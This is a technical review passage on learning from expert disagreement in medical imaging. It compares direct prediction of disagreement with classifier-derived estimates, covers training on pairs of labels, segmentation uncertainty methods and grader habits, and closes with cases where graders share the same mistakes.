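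A model that samples each pixel independently probably wouldn't reproduce the spread in graders' areas for a large organ, but the error may be too small to matter. Suppose a prostate covers 10,000 pixels and half of the graders draw its edge one pixel further out, adding a rim of about 350 pixels. The standard deviation of the graders' areas is 175 pixels. If the model samples each rim pixel independently, its standard deviation is about 9 pixels, or 19 times too small. But the graders' standard deviation is itself less than 2% of the prostate's area, and few decisions depend on a difference that small. For the 100-pixel nodule, by contrast, the graders' standard deviation equals the average area.

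Before choosing a model, a developer can compute the mean and variance of the areas the graders marked in each image. A small spread relative to the mean area favours an ordinary network trained on the mean label, provided that few masks are blank and the graders agree on where the object is. A large spread favours a model that samples whole masks, unless the application needs only a map of where graders disagree.

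## Should a model predict the disagreement itself?

A model should predict disagreement directly if a hospital wants to know which cases need a second opinion, but it should learn the distribution of grades if it has to state a probability. The two approaches give different numbers when doctors know something that the model doesn't, and the gap between them is the part of the model's uncertainty that the doctors don't share. In experiments on retinal photographs, direct prediction was 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points better at finding the cases that doctors disagree on. The evidence for later direct methods for segmentation is weaker.

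### Two ways to get a disagreement score

Raghu and colleagues compared two methods. The first trains a classifier on the share of doctors who gave each grade, then computes the spread from the predicted shares. If the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the predicted chance that two doctors disagree is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Researchers still use this method. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a model on soft labels from several experts to estimate data uncertainty.

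In the second route, the developer first computes the spread of each image's grades, then trains the model to output that number, so the model doesn't have to predict a grade.

With unlimited data, the two routes agree if the model receives all the information the doctors have. Often it doesn't, because doctors may also know a patient's age, symptoms and history. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees explaining their readings of 50,312 chest X-rays. They referred to clinical context in 54.9% of the readings where the original report contained it. A model that receives only the X-ray has to predict opinions based partly on information it lacks.

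### How much the first route overstates disagreement

Let $p$ be the share of doctors who would say yes for a patient, given everything they can see, and let $x$ be the model's input. Patients with the same $x$ can have different values of $p$. A model trained on the doctors' labels learns the average of $p$ over those patients, written $\bar p$, and disagreement is then computed as $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. A model trained to predict disagreement directly learns the average of $2p(1-p)$, which is how often two doctors disagree about one of those patients.

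The curve $2p(1-p)$ is concave, so averaging before applying it can only raise the result. The difference is

$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathbb{E}[2p(1-p)\mid x] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p\mid x).$$

Raghu and colleagues prove this for any number of grades and call the difference a bias. If the developer measures spread by variance instead of the chance of disagreement, the bias for a yes/no label is $\mathrm{Var}(p\mid x)$. With ordered grades, it is the variance of the doctors' expected grade given $x$. They also prove that the second route has no bias if the training targets are right. However, a spread computed from two or three grades is too low on average.

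Their example has two equally common groups of patients. A measurement follows a bell curve centred on −1 in the first group and on +1 in the second, each with a standard deviation of 1. Doctors see the measurement and name the group. For a measurement $o$, a doctor names the second group with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{2o}}{1+e^{2o}}.$$

At $o = 2$ the probability is 0.982, so two doctors disagree 2 × 0.982 × 0.018 = 3.5% of the time. At $o = -2$ the probability is 0.018, and the doctors disagree just as rarely.

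The model sees only the absolute value, 2. The patient is equally likely to have a measurement of +2 or −2, so a good classifier gives each group 50%, and the first route reports that doctors will disagree 50% of the time. The second route learns 3.5%, since that is the rate in both cases. The first route gives 50% for every patient:

| Absolute value of the measurement | How often two doctors disagree | First route | Second route |
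|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% | 39% |
| 1 | 21% | 50% | 21% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 50% | 3.5% |

The classifier here is perfect for its input. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the sign is missing.

### The bias is uncertainty that the model really has

The word "bias" suggests that the first route makes a mistake. It does, if the aim is to estimate how often doctors disagree. But the law of total variance shows that the extra amount is real uncertainty about the label:

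$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)}_{\text{0.250}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)\mid x]}_{\text{0.018}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p\mid x)}_{\text{0.232}}.$$

The numbers are for an absolute value of 2. The first term on the right is the doctors' disagreement, and the second comes from the missing sign. Someone who knows only the absolute value can't tell which group a doctor will name, and 93% of that uncertainty is not disagreement among the doctors. A classifier that predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated against the doctors' labels.

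The second route gives the chance that two doctors disagree about the same patient, while the first gives the chance that they disagree when each examines a different patient and the model can't tell the two patients apart.

A hospital deciding which patients would benefit from a second opinion needs the first of these chances. At an absolute value of 2, a second doctor would confirm the first one 96.5% of the time, so the appointment is more useful for a patient near 0. The classifier's score can't guide that choice because it is the same for every patient.

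The 3.5% would be badly misleading as a measure of the model's confidence, though, because it is only a prediction that doctors will agree, not of what they will conclude. If the model has to state a probability, for example because no doctor has examined the patient yet, the right answer is 50%.

A system that does both jobs needs both numbers. When the classifier is unsure, one doctor can settle the case if predicted disagreement is low, but the case may need several doctors if predicted disagreement is high. Predicted disagreement should never exceed the first route's score, so if it does, at least one of the two models is wrong.

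### One model for both numbers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, get both the calibrated probability and the disagreement from one model by training it to predict pairs of answers. The developer collects two independent labels for each example and trains the model on the pair with ordinary cross-entropy. In the two-group example, at an absolute value of 2, a model that learned this perfectly would give 48.2% to both doctors naming the first group, 48.2% to both naming the second, and 3.5% to a split. Adding up the pairs gives each group a calibrated probability of 50%, and the 3.5% is the predicted rate of disagreement.

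The paper's title refers to a student who copies. Here, copying means seeing the first doctor's answer before predicting the second's. If the model does this, its probability that the second doctor gives the same answer rises from 50% to 96.5%, because the first answer reveals the missing sign. If the model already knew the doctors' probabilities, seeing the first answer wouldn't change its prediction. Multiplying the original probability by the increase gives 0.5 × 0.465 = 0.232, which equals $\mathrm{Var}(p\mid x)$. Johnson and colleagues prove that this equality holds whenever the model is calibrated on pairs.

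On CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about 51 labels each, their variance estimates were better calibrated than those of several standard methods. They also showed why training several networks and comparing them is a poor substitute. In a synthetic test, the networks all missed the same rapid changes in the true probability, so their predictions were similar and the estimated uncertainty was low where they were wrong.

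This approach is closely related to calibration on pairs of labels, which Ahdritz and colleagues later extended to larger sets. They point out that neither method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty about a patient's health outcome, because the outcome happens only once, whereas a developer can ask a second doctor for an opinion.

### Does direct prediction work better in practice?

Raghu and colleagues first trained small networks on mixtures of four or five bell curves, again showing the networks only absolute values. They measured AUC, the chance that a random high-disagreement case gets a higher score than a random low-disagreement one, so guessing would give 50%. With data in 3, 5 and 10 dimensions, the direct models scored 74.6%, 71.2% and 63.4%, and the classifiers scored 69.1%, 62.0% and 56.0%.

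In the second test, no information was hidden from the model. The test used photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), blurred at four strengths. Each image got three randomly drawn labels, which were always right for unblurred images and became less reliable with more blur, down to a 0.52 probability of being right for the blurriest. The direct model reached 88.0% on the house numbers and 85.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.8% and 79.1% for the classifier.

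The direct model probably scored close to the best possible on the house numbers. At the four blur strengths, three drawn labels fail to match 0%, 22%, 68% and 85% of the time. If the four strengths were equally common, a model that knew the exact blur of every image would score about 88.3%. The task therefore amounts to detecting blur, which a model can learn without recognising digits, whereas the classifier has to learn the digits as well.

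The theorem can still apply when the model receives the whole image, because the network itself can lose information. Johnson and colleagues describe a calibrated model as sorting inputs into groups and outputting the average for each group. If a network fails to distinguish two images, $x$ is effectively the group containing both, and the same bias appears.

The main test used the retinal photographs graded from 1 to 5. Most images had one to three grades, and on more than 20% of images doctors disagreed about whether the grade reached 3, the point at which a patient needs a specialist. The classifier learned to predict the share of doctors who gave each grade. Raghu and colleagues built a stronger version by retraining a small network on the classifier's internal features, using only images with several grades, and adjusting its temperature. The direct models used the same features.

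| Disagreement score | Classifier | Stronger classifier | Best direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 70.6% | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| Chance of disagreement | 73.4% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Entropy | not tested | 75.5% | 77.2% |

Models trained to predict disagreement directly beat the stronger classifier by 4.2 points on variance and 1.5 on the chance of disagreement. They kept their advantage with smaller shares of the training data. A direct model trained on one of these scores also beat the classifiers on the other.

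These results support direct prediction better than they support the theorem, because the theorem is about the size of the score and AUC depends only on how the score orders the images. If the first route overstated disagreement by the same amount for every image, its AUC would not change. The bias lowers AUC only when it varies enough to put images in the wrong order, as in the two-group example.

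Raghu and colleagues converted each spread score to a yes/no label, "high" or "low", and trained the direct models on that. For the chance of disagreement, the cut-off was 0.3, so any disagreement among two or three grades counted as high. Training on the raw scores with squared error "performed poorly", and training on soft targets gave an AUC of 76.3%, slightly below the stronger classifier's 76.6%. Some of the direct models' advantage therefore probably comes from training on the same yes/no label used in the test.

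Another experiment does fit the theory. When the small network used the classifier's final scores for each grade instead of its internal features, its AUC for predicting the chance of disagreement fell from 78.1% to 75.9%. The last layer of a grade classifier seems to discard information about which images doctors disagree on.

### Cases where the usual grade is wrong

Doctors can agree and still be wrong, so Raghu and colleagues ran a second evaluation on a small set of images with much better labels. Each image typically had more than ten individual grades from specialists, plus a consensus grade that three doctors settled on after grading the image and discussing it. Without retraining any models, they tested whether a model's disagreement score could pick out the images where the usual individual grade differed from the consensus.

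| Individual grade compared with the consensus | Four classifier versions (AUC) | Four direct models (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common grade | 77.9–79.0% | 79.8–81.0% |
| Median grade | 78.0–78.9% | 79.7–80.9% |
| Most common grade, where it is "no disease" | 80.2–81.3% | 82.7–84.6% |
| Median grade, where it is "no disease" | 77.0–79.2% | 80.2–81.9% |
| Needs a specialist or not | 84.2–85.5% | 85.9–86.2% |

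Every direct model beat every classifier in every row. The differences are small, and the table doesn't include variation between runs, but the best direct model beat the classifiers in all 20 comparisons, which would be surprising if the two approaches were equally good. The largest gain is in the third row, which covers images where most doctors saw no disease and a second look could catch a missed diagnosis.

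Another test was to rank the images by the average distance between the individual grades and the consensus grade. The direct models' rankings had correlations of 0.665 to 0.682 with the true ranking, and the classifiers' had 0.638 to 0.660. Rankings computed from a random subset of the doctors' grades reached 0.641 with four doctors and 0.676 with five, so using a direct model instead of a classifier improved the ranking about as much as adding one doctor per image. The comparison favours the doctors, because their ranking used the consensus grade and the models had only the photograph.

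*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) builds on the finding that disagreement is predictable, but uses the amount of disagreement on each example to weight a classifier's errors rather than to choose cases for review.

### Predicting disagreement in segmentation

In segmentation, the simplest disagreement map comes from the first route. A network trained on the mean label outputs $q$ at each pixel, and $q(1-q)$ estimates the graders' variance. Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *EDUE*, train on the variance directly. Their network is a U-Net with an extra output layer, called a head, after each of its five decoder stages, so it draws five masks in a single pass. The loss has two parts:

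1. The variance of the five predictions at each pixel should match the variance of the graders' masks there. The penalty is the root mean squared difference between the two maps.
2. Each mask should also fit the labels. Four heads train with cross-entropy on a randomly chosen grader's mask, and the last head trains on the soft average of all the masks.

Hu and colleagues reported that matching variances directly did not work well. Here the cross-entropy term trains the heads towards the more common answer, which variance alone can't identify. But the two terms of the loss conflict. Where graders split evenly, cross-entropy pushes every head towards 0.5, so the variance across heads is 0. Matching the graders' variance of about 0.25 requires some heads near 0 and the others near 1. The result depends on how the two terms are weighted, and the predicted variance is probably too small.

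Abutalip and colleagues tested EDUE on 95 retinal photographs and on scans of 44 patients with head and neck tumours. Six glaucoma experts had outlined the optic disc and the cup inside it in the photographs, and two to four experts had graded each patient's scans. The table compares EDUE with a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks. The image scores are rank correlations between the total predicted variance and the graders' total variance. The pixel scores are correlations between the maps of predicted variance and grader variance.

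| Structure | Image, ensemble | Image, EDUE | Pixel, ensemble | Pixel, EDUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | 0.472 | 0.703 | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| Optic cup | 0.349 | 0.689 | 0.607 | 0.735 |
| Tumour | 0.184 | 0.904 | 0.314 | 0.456 |
| Lymph nodes | 0.158 | 0.816 | 0.348 | 0.492 |

Abutalip and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 55% per image and 23% per pixel. Both figures seem to be the gain divided by EDUE's own score, since that calculation reproduces them. The per-image figure also includes a second kind of correlation. The gain per pixel is about 32% when divided by the ensemble's score, as is usual.

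The image correlations are less impressive than they look. A larger tumour has a longer edge and so more disputed pixels, which means a method can get a high correlation from tumour size alone. An earlier one-pass method, not trained to match the graders' variance, scored 0.810 on the tumours, though it scored −0.630 on the optic disc. As with Hu and colleagues' maps, a correlation also can't show whether the predicted variance is too small everywhere.

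The more serious gap is that EDUE wasn't compared with $q(1-q)$ from an ordinary network trained on the mean label. An ensemble measures how much networks differ from each other, and there is little reason to expect that to match how much doctors differ. EDUE was also slightly worse at drawing the structures, with a Dice overlap of 0.856 against 0.874 on the cup and 0.788 against 0.829 on the tumours. The ensemble was best overall at flagging badly drawn masks.

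*LEXU* (Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) appears to present a later version of the same method, with the same aim and largely the same developers. It reports the same 55% and 23%, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Predicting one number for a whole image

Predicting the disagreement directly has another advantage when the target is a single score for a whole outline, because the mean label may not determine that score. Suppose two graders mark the whole 100-pixel nodule and two mark nothing. The mean label is 0.5 at every pixel, and the average Dice over the six pairs of graders is 0.33, if two blank masks count as a perfect match. If instead one grader marks the whole nodule, one the left half, one the right half and one nothing, the mean label is still 0.5 at every pixel, but the average Dice is 0.22.

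Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, trained models to predict this average directly from photographs of skin lesions. Their dataset has 5,111 masks for 2,394 images from 15 annotators. Each model outputs one number between 0 and 1 rather than an outline of the lesion, and training penalises that number's distance from the measured agreement.

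The best of 13 networks predicted the agreement scores with a mean absolute error of 0.108. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so with a mean squared error of 0.026 the model explains a little under half of their variation. Much of the rest may be noise in the target, since 2,130 of the images have only two masks and their "average" agreement is a single comparison. In one case the two masks didn't overlap, but the model predicted an agreement of 0.635. Abhishek and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a bad label, because the model had located the lesion correctly.

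Annotators agreed slightly less about malignant lesions than benign ones, with average agreement scores of 0.753 and 0.791, so agreement is a weak clue to the diagnosis. Training one network to predict both agreement and diagnosis raised balanced accuracy at diagnosis by 4.2% on average across several networks and five datasets. The benefit depended on giving most of the weight to the diagnosis. When the diagnosis got only a tenth of the weight, all three networks did worse than a network trained on diagnosis alone.

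Sharma and colleagues had far more readers per image, between 2 and 36, but got a less convincing result. They fine-tuned a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to predict how often radiologists disagree about each finding on a chest X-ray. On 300 test images, the average predicted rate was 36.0% and the observed rate was 31.8%. They describe the two rates as closely aligned.

The results for individual findings don't support that description. Radiologists disagreed least about "no finding" (26.4%), where the model predicted the most disagreement (39.2%). Across the nine findings, the model was off by 6.1 points on average, while guessing 31.8% for every finding would have been off by 2.5. Averages like these also can't show whether the model ranks individual X-rays correctly, which matters most for choosing cases.

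They also trained the model to predict how often AI systems disagree with radiologists, and they suggest a separate use for each prediction. Cases with high predicted disagreement among radiologists would go to a more experienced reader. If the model predicts high disagreement between AI and radiologists, the doctor would be warned not to rely on the AI's answer.

### Supervising uncertainty without several graders

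Most datasets have one mask per image, so there is no disagreement to train on. Some researchers instead specify how uncertainty should behave and penalise a model that breaks the rules. *Uncertainty-Supervised Interpretable and Robust Evidential Segmentation* (Li, Sui and colleagues, 2025) and its extension PriUS, *Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026), use three rules. As stated in the PriUS paper, uncertainty should be lower where the contrast at a boundary is stronger, higher where the image is noisier, and lower further from any boundary.

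The losses act mainly on the order of the uncertainties. For two boundary pixels with contrast $g_i$ and $g_j$ and uncertainty $u_i$ and $u_j$, the contrast loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ (u_i-u_j)(g_i-g_j)\big).$$

If the sharper pixel has the higher uncertainty, the product is positive and the model is penalized. If the order is right, the loss is zero, whatever the size of the difference. Far from any boundary, both versions also push uncertainty towards zero. Near a boundary, the losses train the model to rank pixels by uncertainty but don't set how uncertain each pixel should be, so they can't make an uncertainty there match a frequency.

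PriUS was the only one of six methods whose uncertainty moved in the expected direction for all three properties on all three test datasets. On heart MRI scans, its uncertainty had a rank correlation of −0.597 with contrast, while the other methods ranged from −0.040 to 0.104. This is good evidence that the losses work, but because the test checks the same properties that the training enforces, it doesn't show that the rules themselves are right.

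One reason for doubt is that in the 2025 study, the new losses reduced the overlap between the model's uncertainty and its actual mistakes on photographs of the optic disc and cup. The overlap score was 0.337 without the new losses and 0.275 with all of them. Li, Sui and colleagues acknowledge that this score can suffer in exchange for interpretability.

The rules describe doubt about where an edge runs, so they would also miss an important kind of expert disagreement, which is whether there is anything to outline. Radiologists often disagree about this on the lung scans. For example, two radiologists might outline a small, sharp-edged spot on a clean lung scan as a nodule while two others judge it to be something else. The contrast rule would assign low uncertainty at the edge of the spot, and the distance rule would assign even less in the middle, but the graders' variance would be 0.25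 at every pixel of the spot.

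## When is expert disagreement the wrong target?

Expert disagreement is a poor target when there are too few labels to measure it, or when it reflects the graders' habits rather than the images. It also misleads when all the graders make the same mistake, because their unanimous labels teach the model to be confident in the wrong answer. It can't teach a model how unsure to be about images unlike any the graders saw. Collecting a second label per image and recording who drew each outline help a lot with scarce labels and grader habits. Dealing with shared mistakes and unfamiliar images requires information that graders can't supply, such as biopsy results or a separate estimate of model uncertainty.

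### Too few graders

Suppose 10% of all experts would say yes at a pixel. Four randomly chosen graders will all say no about 66% of the time, which makes the pixel look undisputed. The mean label is still right on average, because panels with a yes vote overshoot by enough to make up for the rest, but the variance is not right on average.

Let $p$ be the share of all experts who would say yes, and $\hat p$ the share among $D$ randomly chosen graders. The average of $\hat p$ is $p$, and its variance from panel to panel is $p(1-p)/D$. The average of $\hat p^2$ is therefore $p^2 + p(1-p)/D$, and the measured variance averages

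$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p(1-\hat p)] = p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{D} = \frac{D-1}{D}\,p(1-p).$$

With four graders the measured variance is 25% too low on average, and with one grader it is always zero. For a pixel where 10% of experts would say yes, the true variance is 0.09:

| Graders | Average measured variance | Chance that all graders agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.045 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.068 | 66% |
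| 10 | 0.081 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.088 | 0.5% |

Multiplying the measured variance by $D/(D-1)$, where $D \ge 2$ is the number of graders, removes the bias but not the noise. With four graders, the corrected variance at this pixel is 0 for 66% of panels, 0.25 for 30% and 0.33 for 5%. No panel gives the true value of 0.09, but the average over many panels does, so a model trained with squared error on the corrected variances can still learn it.

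The correction doesn't help a developer who turns disagreement into a yes/no label, as Raghu and colleagues did when they counted any disagreement among two or three grades as high. If 10% of doctors would dissent on a patient, that patient gets the "high" label 18% of the time with two doctors and 27% with three. If some clinics collect more grades than others, the model will partly learn which clinic an image came from.

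Four unanimous votes are also weak evidence about any single image. Even if 53% of experts would say yes, four chosen at random would all say no about 5% of the time. One response is to train on constraints that the label distribution has to satisfy, instead of treating the four votes as an exact distribution. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) does this, which allows for the uncertainty that remains after the votes. Its guarantee holds only if the constraints are valid, and it covers the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction, not the calibration of the resulting range.

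The best reply to the shortage of graders is that errors in the mean label partly cancel over many similar images. One label per example was enough to fit a temperature for the same reason. This may also explain a result in *Hierarchical Uncertainty Estimation for Medical Image Segmentation Networks* (Bai and Bai, 2023), which trained a mask-sampling model using one expert's outline per lung patch. On lesions that all four radiologists had marked, the model's GED against the four was 0.289, better than PHiSeg's 0.323. Because the lung-scan files list the radiologists in no fixed order, the outlines probably came from a mixture of radiologists, so the training data included a range of opinions.

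For a yes/no label, a developer can calculate the spread from the model's prediction $q$ as $q(1-q)$, which doesn't depend on the number of graders. But Raghu and colleagues proved that this estimate is too high wherever the model gives the same output to images that experts see differently. The uncorrected variance among a few graders, by contrast, is too low.

Collecting more labels costs money, and *Confidence Contours* (2023) tested a cheaper substitute, in which one annotator marks a lower and an upper bound for the outline. On lung images, this took 44 seconds on average, against 27 for a single outline, so it was faster than collecting two people's single outlines. The student annotators generally found single outlines less demanding. The main weakness is that a range shows only one person's doubt. If one radiologist is sure a spot is a nodule and another is sure it isn't, neither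 range will show the disagreement.

### Correcting a model with pairs of labels

A second independent label per scan lets a developer separate the graders' disagreement from the model's own uncertainty. If each grader says yes to a given scan with probability $p$, both say yes with probability $p^2$. For example, a model might output 0.5 for a group of scans in which $p$ is 0.2 for half and 0.8 for the rest. Both graders would then say yes to (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 34% of the scans. The variance of $p$, which is the model's own uncertainty, is 0.34 − 0.5² = 0.09. The uncertainty from grader disagreement is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16.

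Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, use this product to measure how wrong a model's uncertainty is. The model outputs a probability $m$ and an estimate $\sigma^2$ of its own uncertainty. Among examples with the same two outputs, let $\eta_1$ be the share of yes labels and $\eta_2$ the share of yes-yes pairs. The error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\eta_1 - m| + \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_2 - (m^2+\sigma^2)|,$$

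and it is zero when both outputs mean what they should. To correct the model, the developer replaces $m$ with $\eta_1$ and $\sigma^2$ with $\eta_2 - \eta_1^2$.

Hardly any two examples have exactly the same outputs, so Ahdritz and colleagues sort examples into bins. Ciosek and colleagues instead add a little random noise to the model's outputs and fit smooth curves for $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. They prove that the error of their estimate shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of doubly labelled examples, and that no method can do much better. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many doubly labelled examples.

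In a synthetic test with 20 deliberately undertrained networks, the networks' estimate of their own uncertainty had a correlation of 0.10 with the true value. Correction with 20,000 pairs of labels raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

Ciosek and colleagues also tried the method on 300 items, each labelled for weather sentiment by 20 online workers. They used it to pick the 5% of items most likely to divide two new workers. Items picked with the corrected scores produced 46.4 disagreements per 100 checked, against 30.9 when only the average prediction was corrected and 49.8 with perfect knowledge. The labels are real, but the researchers constructed the model's scores so that neither output was informative without the other. A real model would probably gain less.

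Johnson and colleagues provide better evidence about real networks, because they trained on pairs from the start. They tested several methods on CIFAR-10H, which has enough labels per photograph to check a model's estimate of its own error. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each photograph. The table compares each method's predicted squared error with its actual squared error, which would be equal for an ideal method.

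| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| One network, with all uncertainty counted as its own | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks' actual error nearly tripled between the two versions, but they predicted the same error on both, probably because they shared the same mistakes, as in the synthetic test. The network trained on pairs predicted its error closely both times and was as accurate as the eight networks together (94.9%). It was the better of two networks that Johnson and colleagues trained on pairs. The other predicted an error of 0.052 against an actual 0.068, still much closer than the alternatives.

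Ahdritz and colleagues trained a network on 45,000 ordinary CIFAR images, then calibrated it with sets of labels from half of CIFAR-10H. Their estimates of data uncertainty became more accurate as the sets grew, with a clear benefit beyond two labels. This is consistent with the product calculation, because they measured uncertainty by entropy, and two labels determine the variance but not the entropy.

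Larger sets of labels need more examples, and many more when there are many classes. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, for one group of yes/no examples, about 1,000 pairs or 1,300 sets of four are enough to estimate the distribution of labels to within 0.1, 95% of the time. With ten classes, their bound for the same accuracy rises to about 8,200 pairs or 100,000 sets of four. Fewer may be enough in practice. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open whether a fixed budget is better spent on more labels per image or on more images. For an outline, where each pixel is a yes/no question, having two graders label many images seems a sensible default.

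### Graders with habits

Suppose two of four radiologists always draw the edge of a nodule one pixel further out than the other two. The mean label in that one-pixel rim is then 0.5 on every scan, whether the edge is sharp or blurred. A model that outputs 0.5 there is perfectly calibrated against the panel, but its uncertainty contains no information about the image.

Jungo and colleagues showed that networks learn this kind of disagreement. They created 100 artificial images, each with a known outline and five simulated observers whose outlines differed only on the right-hand side. Even when the edges in the images were sharp, a network trained on all the observers' labels was uncertain on the right. Its score for uncertainty in the disputed regions was 0.68, against 0.54 for a network trained on the majority label. They counted this as a success because they wanted the network to reflect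 the experts' disagreement. But a doctor would be wrong to take the uncertainty as a sign of a blurred edge.

Real datasets contain habits of this kind, partly because annotators use different tools and follow different instructions. In *That Label's Got Style*, Zepf, Petersen and colleagues (2023) studied two examples. The first was a set of skin-lesion photographs. Some outlines came from a semi-automatic tool supervised by an expert, some from an algorithm whose results experts accepted, and some from specialists who drew rough polygons by hand. The second was a set of 651 microscope images of single cells, which researchers outlined either in detail or more loosely.

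They trained the Probabilistic U-Net in three ways and measured how much larger its masks were, on average, than the detailed outlines:

| Training | Skin lesions (pixels) | Cells (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| All outlines, style not recorded | 6,019 | 370 |
| Detailed outlines only | 4,879 | 584 |
| All outlines, with the style as an input | 311 | 43 |

The first error in the table is about 9% of the whole photograph. Discarding the loose outlines didn't solve the problem, possibly because that left only 62 detailed outlines of skin lesions for training. Telling the model which style each outline had, and then asking for the detailed style, nearly removed the average error.

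The errors on individual images were still large. On the cells, their standard deviation was 417 pixels with the style as an input and 402 without it, so the gain came from errors in opposite directions cancelling out. With another model, the stochastic segmentation network, knowing the style helped on the cells (262 pixels against 1,534 with detailed outlines alone) but not on the skin lesions (3,199 against 3,142). The skin dataset also has only 300 outlines.

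The generalised energy distance (GED) barely reflected the problem. Against all the outlines together, the Probabilistic U-Net scored 0.57 on the skin lesions without the style and 0.55 with it, and 0.61 both times on the cells. This is expected because the score counts the mixture of styles as the right answer. A good GED therefore doesn't show that a model has learned which images are ambiguous.

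#### Separating a grader's bias from their inconsistency

If the dataset records who drew each outline, a model can estimate the habits itself. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process*, did this for 6,644 ultrasound images of the prostate. Three researchers had outlined each image, and a clinician had produced a better reference outline. For every pixel, the model estimates a reference score with mean $\tau$ and variance $\eta^2$, which depends only on the image. Grader $a$ then adds a fixed bias $\mu_a$ and random variation with variance $\sigma_a^2$. The probability that this grader marks the pixel is

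$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau+\mu_a}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2+\sigma_a^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

The researchers had quite different marking habits. The last column gives the chance that each would mark a pixel where the reference score is exactly zero, meaning that the odds from the image alone are even.

| Researcher | Bias | Variance | Chance of marking an even-odds pixel |
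|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.208 | 60% |
| 2 | −1.042 | 0.946 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.772 | 0.738 | 72% |

The second researcher draws tight outlines and the third draws generous ones. The model had a lower calibration error for all four sets of labels than separate networks each trained on one person's outlines (0.025 to 0.040, against 0.029 to 0.053), and its overlap was equal or better.

Li and colleagues also varied the bias and the variance artificially and found that bias harmed calibration against the clinician's outline much more. They suggest using such results to decide how to spend a labelling budget. The finding follows partly from the formula, though, because a large variance only pulls probabilities towards 50%. The largest variance they tried lowers a prediction of 98% to 84%, while the largest bias lowers it to 16%. It is still sensible to conclude that clear instructions, by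 making graders' habits more alike, are likely to improve calibration more than asking each grader to label everything twice.

The model gives each person one bias and one variance for all images, so it can't represent a radiologist who is generous with faint nodules and strict with bright ones. Li and colleagues plan to let disagreement depend on the image.

Developers can check graders for habits before training a model. *Impact of individual rater style on deep learning uncertainty* (2021) defines a grader's bias as the average difference in volume between their masks and the majority's, and consistency as the standard deviation of that difference. A grader whose masks are always about 30 voxels larger than the majority's has a habit, which a model can learn and remove. If the differences average zero but vary by 30 voxels in either direction, the grader is either erratic or responding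 to something in the images.

#### Skill, and a change of panel

Graders' habits also come from experience. The three radiation oncologists who outlined brain-tumour cavities for Jungo and colleagues had two, four and more than six years of experience, and the mean label counts them equally. Giving more weight to the better graders requires knowing who they are. *Calibrate the inter-observer segmentation uncertainty via diagnosis-first principle* (2022) notes that some methods need the user to supply each grader's expertise in advance. Others estimate it partly from the structure of the image, and these perform badly on ambiguous images, where expertise matters most.

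Even a well-estimated target describes only the panel that produced it. If the researcher who drew tight outlines in the prostate study were replaced by another who drew generous ones, the average chance of a yes at an even-odds pixel would rise from 51% to 68%, with no change in any image. A model calibrated against the old panel would then be off by 17 points there. If the two panels differ only in how often they say yes, refitting the calibration on the new panel's outlines would fix this, and one outline per image can provide enough labels. If they disagree about which images are difficult, the model needs retraining.

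### Graders who agree and are wrong

When every grader makes the same mistake, their labels have zero spread and the mean label is exactly 0 or 1. Cross-entropy then keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer, and the model can look perfectly calibrated against the graders.

More graders help only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each radiologist misses 20% of cancers. If their misses are independent, four radiologists all miss the same cancer 0.16% of the time. But if they all miss the 20% that look harmless on a CT scan, adding more radiologists won't catch those cancers. A second label for each scan would contain the same mistakes. It separates the graders' uncertainty from the model's, but both are uncertainty about what graders will say, not about whether the patient has cancer.

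Standard evaluations often can't detect an error that graders share, because graders also supplied the reference. In the prostate study, the clinician made the reference outline by refining the majority vote of the three researchers, so an error that all three made could easily remain in it. *Impact of individual rater style on deep learning uncertainty* measures bias against the majority because nothing closer to the truth is available. If all seven people who outlined a set of brain lesions drew them too large by the same amount, each would have a measured bias of about zero.

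Models can have the same assumption built in. Li and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the graders' biases to sum to zero, and the three biases in the table sum to −0.005. Their model also trains on the clinician's outline with its bias fixed at zero, which gives it some reference outside the three researchers. Without such an outline, the penalty amounts to assuming that the average grader is right.

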